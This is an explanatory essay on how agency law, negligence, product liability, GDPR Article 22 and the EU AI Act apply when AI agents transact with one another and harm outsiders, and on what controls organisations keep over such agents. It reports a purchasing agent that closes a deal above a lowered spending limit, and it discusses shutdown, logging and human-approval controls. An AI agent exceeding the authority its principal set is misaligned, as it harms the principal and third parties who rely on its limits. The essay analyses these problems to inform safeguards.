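In common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England and the United States, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its goal. Agency law also covers the *third party* with whom the agent deals. Software cannot consent or fear a lawsuit, so the rules for human agents do not carry over directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats those rules as a list of problems for engineers to solve.

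An agent has *authority* to do what the principal asked and whatever the agent can reasonably take that to include. In one of that article's examples, a boss hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss then picks up the phone, and the assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although a competitor charges $100 and the post office $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss set no limit and the document was urgent. If the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50.

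An agent also owes the principal *loyalty*. An agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the difference. Finally, the law encourages *disclosure*. If an agent with authority tells a seller who the principal is, the contract is between the seller and the principal, but if the agent hides the principal's identity, the seller can hold the agent personally to the contract.

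These rules give the third party a good deal of protection. Suppose a company gives a buyer the title of vice president and then secretly tells her not to sign large contracts. A seller who reasonably relied on the title can still enforce a large contract against the company, because the title gave the buyer *apparent authority*. Without this rule, a company could keep its agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and few people would deal with agents.

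AI agents can create the same problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The seller has done nothing wrong, and under the ordinary rules on apparent authority it would have a good argument for holding the buyer to the deal.

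A person who deals with a company's software can also have a claim outside agency law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal relied on the law about careless statements and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told him.

Rules that make an agent personally liable are less useful when the agent is software, because software has no money. *AI Agents and the Law* predicts that payment systems will fill much of this gap, since online shops check a buyer's card before accepting an order and banks can often reverse mistaken payments. Payment systems help less when nobody pays in advance. For example, if a bot books a restaurant table to resell it and no diner turns up, the restaurant may have nobody to charge.

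A bystander has no contract to enforce and has not relied on anyone's apparent authority. Kolt describes two rules that could help her. A principal is liable for a wrongful act that the agent had authority to commit or that the principal later approved. A principal is also liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent. But the bystander has to prove that somebody acted wrongfully or carelessly, while the seller in the server example can enforce a contract without proving either.

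### What liability does to loyalty

Kolt's case against agents with "single-minded loyalty" to the user also draws on agency law. One human agent may serve several principals, and a trustee may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. When their interests conflict, one solution is to get everyone's consent, but Kolt considers this impractical for an AI agent with millions of users. The trustee comparison is limited because a trust's beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee ignores them, while a bystander whose interests an AI agent considers has no such right unless the law gives her one.

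Liability could protect her even from an agent that cares only about its user. If a company has to pay for the harm its agent causes, it has an interest in avoiding that harm, which a loyal agent should take into account. Changing the agent's goals therefore matters less where the people harmed can make the company pay, and Kolt's objection is strongest where the law doesn't let them. But many harms are too small or too hard to trace for anyone to sue.

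### A delivery date that meant two things

Reid and colleagues also give an example of two agents that interpret the same information differently, each correctly following its own company's date convention. One company's agent orders coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026, meaning 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the date as 3 July.

Suppose the buyer is a dialysis clinic ordering filters. In February its purchasing agent searches the web, chooses a supplier the clinic has never used, and places the order. The supplier's agent confirms it, repeating the date in figures. The filters do not arrive in March, the clinic cancels some sessions, and a patient suffers an injury that costs her $100,000. Both companies had tested their agents on thousands of orders without finding this problem. The patient had no part in the order, and neither agent knew it had anything to do with her.

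Her best claim is probably against the clinic, which owes its patients a duty of care whatever software it uses. If it kept too few spare filters or ignored a missing delivery, she may win without mentioning AI. But suppose the clinic kept a normal stock and made the normal checks, so she has to base her case on the agents.

In *negligence*, she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a foreseeable injury. The supplier may reply that it owed no duty to a patient it had never heard of. Both companies can point to their tests as evidence of reasonable care. She can argue that anyone who lets an agent trade with strangers should make it write out the month. A court might agree, now that Reid and colleagues have published a warning about this mistake. Her case would be much weaker if the agents had failed in a way nobody had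 described. Kolt doubts that liability should depend on foreseeability when agents' behaviour is so hard to predict.

She could also sue the companies that developed the agents. *Product liability* can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, but she must show a defect, and American courts do not always treat software as a product. Under the *component-parts doctrine*, the maker of a part is generally liable only if the part itself was defective, or if the maker helped build it into a product and this made the product defective. Here each agent worked as designed, and the fault lay in their combination, which nobody designed.

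Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains why such a claim is likely to fail. The doctrine assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, but an agent can choose other companies' agents while it works. The purchasing agent's developer is the closest to an assembler, but it did not know about this supplier. A court would have to decide whether building software that finds other agents counts as assembling them.

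An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, a rule called *respondeat superior*. Srinivasan objects that when agents pass tasks between companies, it is unclear whose authority each agent acts under. The clinic's case has a simpler problem, because the rule passes responsibility for a wrong from one party to another, and the patient has not yet shown that there was a wrong.

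Courts can hold several companies jointly liable for one injury, but the patient would need evidence of what each contributed. Srinivasan considers the lack of records the main problem, because agents' exchanges often go unlogged. She is right about many cases, but a perfect log of this order would contain the date 03-07-2026 and two reasonable readings of it, which would explain the injury without showing that anybody was careless. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that better records help when part of the chain is missing or the decisive mistake is hard to find, but that some harms come from many reasonable actions and have no decisive mistake.

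California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan says the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' systems interact. The wording seems broad enough to cover them all. Each company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that another company caused the injury.

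### Paying without proof of fault

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful. The patient would still have to prove that the agents' exchange caused her injury, but not that anyone should have prevented it. A court would then need a rule for dividing the damages, and Srinivasan suggests three that legislators could consider. In the table, the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the purchasing agent's developer and 40% to the bankrupt developer of the supplier's agent.

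| Rule | What the patient can collect |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: she can collect the full amount from either company | $100,000 from the solvent developer, which has little hope of getting $40,000 back |
| Proportional liability: each company pays its own share | $60,000 |
| A presumption that the developer of the agent that started the chain is mainly responsible | Up to $100,000, unless that developer proves that the responsibility lies elsewhere |

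The rules also affect which company has a reason to fix the software. Suppose such mix-ups cause $5,000 of harm a year, and either developer could prevent them for $3,000. If each pays half the damages, each would save only $2,500 from the fix, so neither will make it alone. They could share the cost of the fix, but only if they know about each other. If one of them pays all the damages, it will spend the $3,000.

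Kolt would place liability on whoever can best prevent the harm and can afford to compensate for it, which could favour the presumption. He warns against basing liability only on how much control a company had over its agent, because companies could then escape it by supervising their agents less. Higher standards for specialised agents could also backfire if large developers stop making these agents and leave the work to companies with less money and less safe products.

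Strict liability would also give two sides in a dispute more reason to settle. In the earlier example, a hospital and an insurer could not settle once outsiders bore most of the cost of their fight. If the companies had to compensate those outsiders in full, they would again have a wide range of possible settlements. But they would probably pass some of the cost on to patients through higher prices, and a small company might refuse to let its agents deal with strangers.

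A new European Union product liability directive partly addresses these problems. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and does not require proof of carelessness. In technically difficult cases, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. When judging whether a product was safe enough, the court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. This rule fits the clinic's problem much better than the component-parts doctrine does. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable. However, the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone whose rent went up or who lost a job interview.

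### The right to a human decision

Some laws let a person challenge an automated decision, whether or not anyone was careless, instead of seeking compensation after the harm. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the exception is a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

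In the leading case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had a right only against the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

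In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh the claim.

Article 22 leaves large gaps for outsiders. A company can avoid it by having an employee with real influence over the result make the final decision. It also applies only to decisions about an individual. The dialysis patient could not use it, because the agents were deciding about filters. Nor could a shopper who pays more because two sellers' agents stopped competing.

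The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as *high-risk*, including many of those used in hiring, lending, and life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision, even if a human made it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it may be of little use before those dates.

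American rights vary by state. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result when a company's profiling leads to an important decision about them. They can learn the reason, see the data, and have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong. The law does not cover decisions about employees or job applicants. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require many companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. States also have separate rules for health insurers.

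### One right, two decision-makers

All of these rights assume that someone can identify a decision and the organisation that made it. Suppose two drivers collide in Germany. Their insurers' agents exchange forty messages and agree that each driver was half to blame. One driver insists she had stopped at a red light, but her insurer raises her premium by €900 a year. She had no part in the exchange, so she is a subject of the dispute.

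She can ask her own insurer to have a person review the increase, if a court accepts that €900 is a significant effect. The reviewer could decide that she was not to blame and restore the old premium, so a right against one company can be enough when that company controls the consequence she cares about. But the reviewer cannot change the other insurer's view of the accident. If she asks that insurer for a review, it may reply that it made an offer to another company and did not make a decision about her.

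The SCHUFA ruling gives her an argument, because the court considered which system had strongly influenced the outcome and not just who took the last step. In that case, however, the score went only from the agency to the bank. Here each of the forty messages responded to the one before, so she might have to show how much each company's agent had influenced the result. EU law lets a person use her rights against either of two companies that jointly decide why and how to process her data, but it is doubtful that two insurers on opposite sides of a dispute fit that description.

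An explanation from each company may not fully explain the outcome, either. Her insurer and the other insurer can each say that they accepted half the blame because the other side would not go lower. They may both be telling the truth without explaining why the agents gave so little weight to her account of the red light. She needs someone who can see both sides' records and change the finding for both companies. A patient in a dispute between a hospital and an insurer has a similar problem when one can reverse a refusal but only the other can correct the bill.

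### When nobody governs the whole

Reid and colleagues look at this problem from the companies' side, asking what an organisation can still control as its agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared their report for the government, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026.

| Control | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations agree on rules | Nobody governs the whole |
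|---|---|---|---|
| Records | One log of the whole chain of events | Each organisation signs its own records, and a shared identity system links them | Each organisation has only its own records |
| Identity | Every agent has a named owner | Every participant can check who is behind an agent | Some agents carry voluntary identifiers, but no widely trusted body issues them |
| Stopping agents | The organisation can shut down any of them | A shared platform can delay deals or pause activity | Each organisation can stop only its own |
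| Disputes | The organisation decides | An agreed arbitrator, rules of evidence and cancellation periods | No agreed process |
| Testing | All the agents together | Joint exercises | An organisation's own agents against simulated attackers |

When nobody governs the whole system, an organisation can still limit what its own agents can reach, cap their spending, require a person's approval and shut them down, but it can no longer find out who is behind the agents they deal with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

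Organisations may not notice that they have lost control. A shop that built its agent to talk to human customers is in an open system as soon as one of those customers sends her own agent. In *When AI agents interact*, a summary for Australian businesses, Solomon (2026) advises them to test their agents together, to agree on safeguards with other organisations before the agents interact, and to assume that an anonymous agent may be hostile. This is sensible advice for protecting a business, but it doesn't include telling the people whom the agents affect.

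Shared rules have a similar limit, because they bind and protect only the organisations that sign up to them. If the clinic and its supplier had agreed on what a date means, the patient would have received her treatment. But if they had agreed only on an arbitrator, she would have had no right to a hearing. Organisations also have little reason to adopt controls against behaviour that profits them. Reid and colleagues acknowledge this about price-fixing and conclude that a shared agreement has to make the controls compulsory. If all the sellers are happy with the price-fixing, somebody outside the group may have to insist on compulsory controls.

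The framework combines existing research with advice from practitioners. It is a useful guide to who could act, but it includes no test of how well these controls work together. Reid and colleagues also warn that tests of groups of agents are still far simpler than real use.

### Which safeguards help which outsider

A safeguard that helps one kind of outsider may do little for another.

| Measure | Absent principal | Subject | Bystander |
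|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | Learns whom her agent dealt with | Learns which companies to complain to | Has somebody to sue, if she can connect an agent to the harm |
| Shared logs | Can check whether her agent followed instructions | Has evidence for an appeal, if she may see it | Usually needs a court or regulator to get them |
| Notice | Can step in or change the instructions | Learns that there is something to contest | Hard to reach, except through public notices |
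| Duty to stop and ask a person | Strong help, if the agent asks her | Helps if that person has authority over both sides | Helps only if harm to others triggers it |
| Independent arbitration | Can settle a dispute with the other side | Strong help, if she can start it and be heard | Little help unless the rules admit her |
| Limits on delegation | Prevent the worst mistakes | Keep a person responsible for some decisions | Protect her without any action on her part |

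Identification and logs do the least on their own, but most of the other measures depend on them. Srinivasan wants the law to require a record every time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Technical standards for such records already exist, and the US standards agency NIST began work on agents' identities in February 2026. Someone would still need to check the records, because a company's signature on a log shows only that the company stands by it. The two drivers' insurers could also produce a complete log that neither driver has a right to read.

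Notice is most valuable to a subject. The driver can contest a finding of blame only if she hears about it before her time to object runs out. A bystander is much harder to notify. The clinic's agent could not have warned the patient, because it had not detected that the date was ambiguous.

Restrictions on what agents may do alone would have helped that patient most. The clinic could have required a person to approve the first order of medical supplies from any new supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms before they commit, which would have revealed the mistake if the agents had written out the month. Agency law has long limited delegation by people. Kolt explains that a human agent can usually appoint a *subagent* only in an emergency or if the agent reasonably believes that the principal would consent. A comparable rule for AI agents would have barred the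 clinic's agent from handing the order to a second agent without permission, but would not by itself have stopped the clinic's agent from choosing a strange supplier.

Arbitration would suit the driver best. An arbitrator could hear her account, read both insurers' logs and make a finding that binds both companies. The arbitrator would have to be independent in practice, since the insurers would return with thousands of cases and she would probably appear only once. If the insurers choose and pay the arbitrators, she has reason to worry that arbitrators will favor them to get more cases.

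### Cost, delay and reviewers who only approve

These measures can also hurt outsiders. A waiting period before a deal becomes final gives a person time to catch a mistake, but a clinic that needs filters tomorrow cannot use a supplier whose orders take two days to clear. An insurer that earns interest on money it has not yet paid out may want the delay, so a rule that stops its agent whenever the two sides disagree gives it a reason to disagree. A deadline for the human who takes over would reduce this problem, but the company would need enough people to meet it.

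Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that an operator trying to do so might have no legal protection against claims from everyone it disrupted. Complete logs raise a privacy problem, since they can contain medical or financial details that people never agreed to share with the other company.

Human review is expensive if reviewers do more than approve what the agents decided. Suppose a company's agents refuse 2,000 requests a day. One person working eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each. Giving each request five minutes would take 21 people. Companies will be tempted to hire only one person, which makes the refusals look like human decisions and may make them harder to challenge under a law that covers only automated decisions.

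Reid and colleagues describe ways to detect this. A company can limit each reviewer's workload, and add decisions it knows are wrong to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only 30 of 100, most real mistakes of the same kind are probably getting through. The company can also leave some cases entirely to people, so they do not forget how to decide without the software. An outside regulator would have to see the results, because a company that finds its reviewers are missing most mistakes has little reason to tell the people it refused.

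To save money, companies can let agents handle low-risk decisions and send the rest to people. Reid and colleagues recommend this, and it is probably unavoidable when a company makes millions of decisions. But how well this protects people depends on whose risk the company measures. If it looks only at its own possible losses, it will have a person check a $50,000 purchase and let an agent refuse a $200 claim from someone who needs the money for rent.
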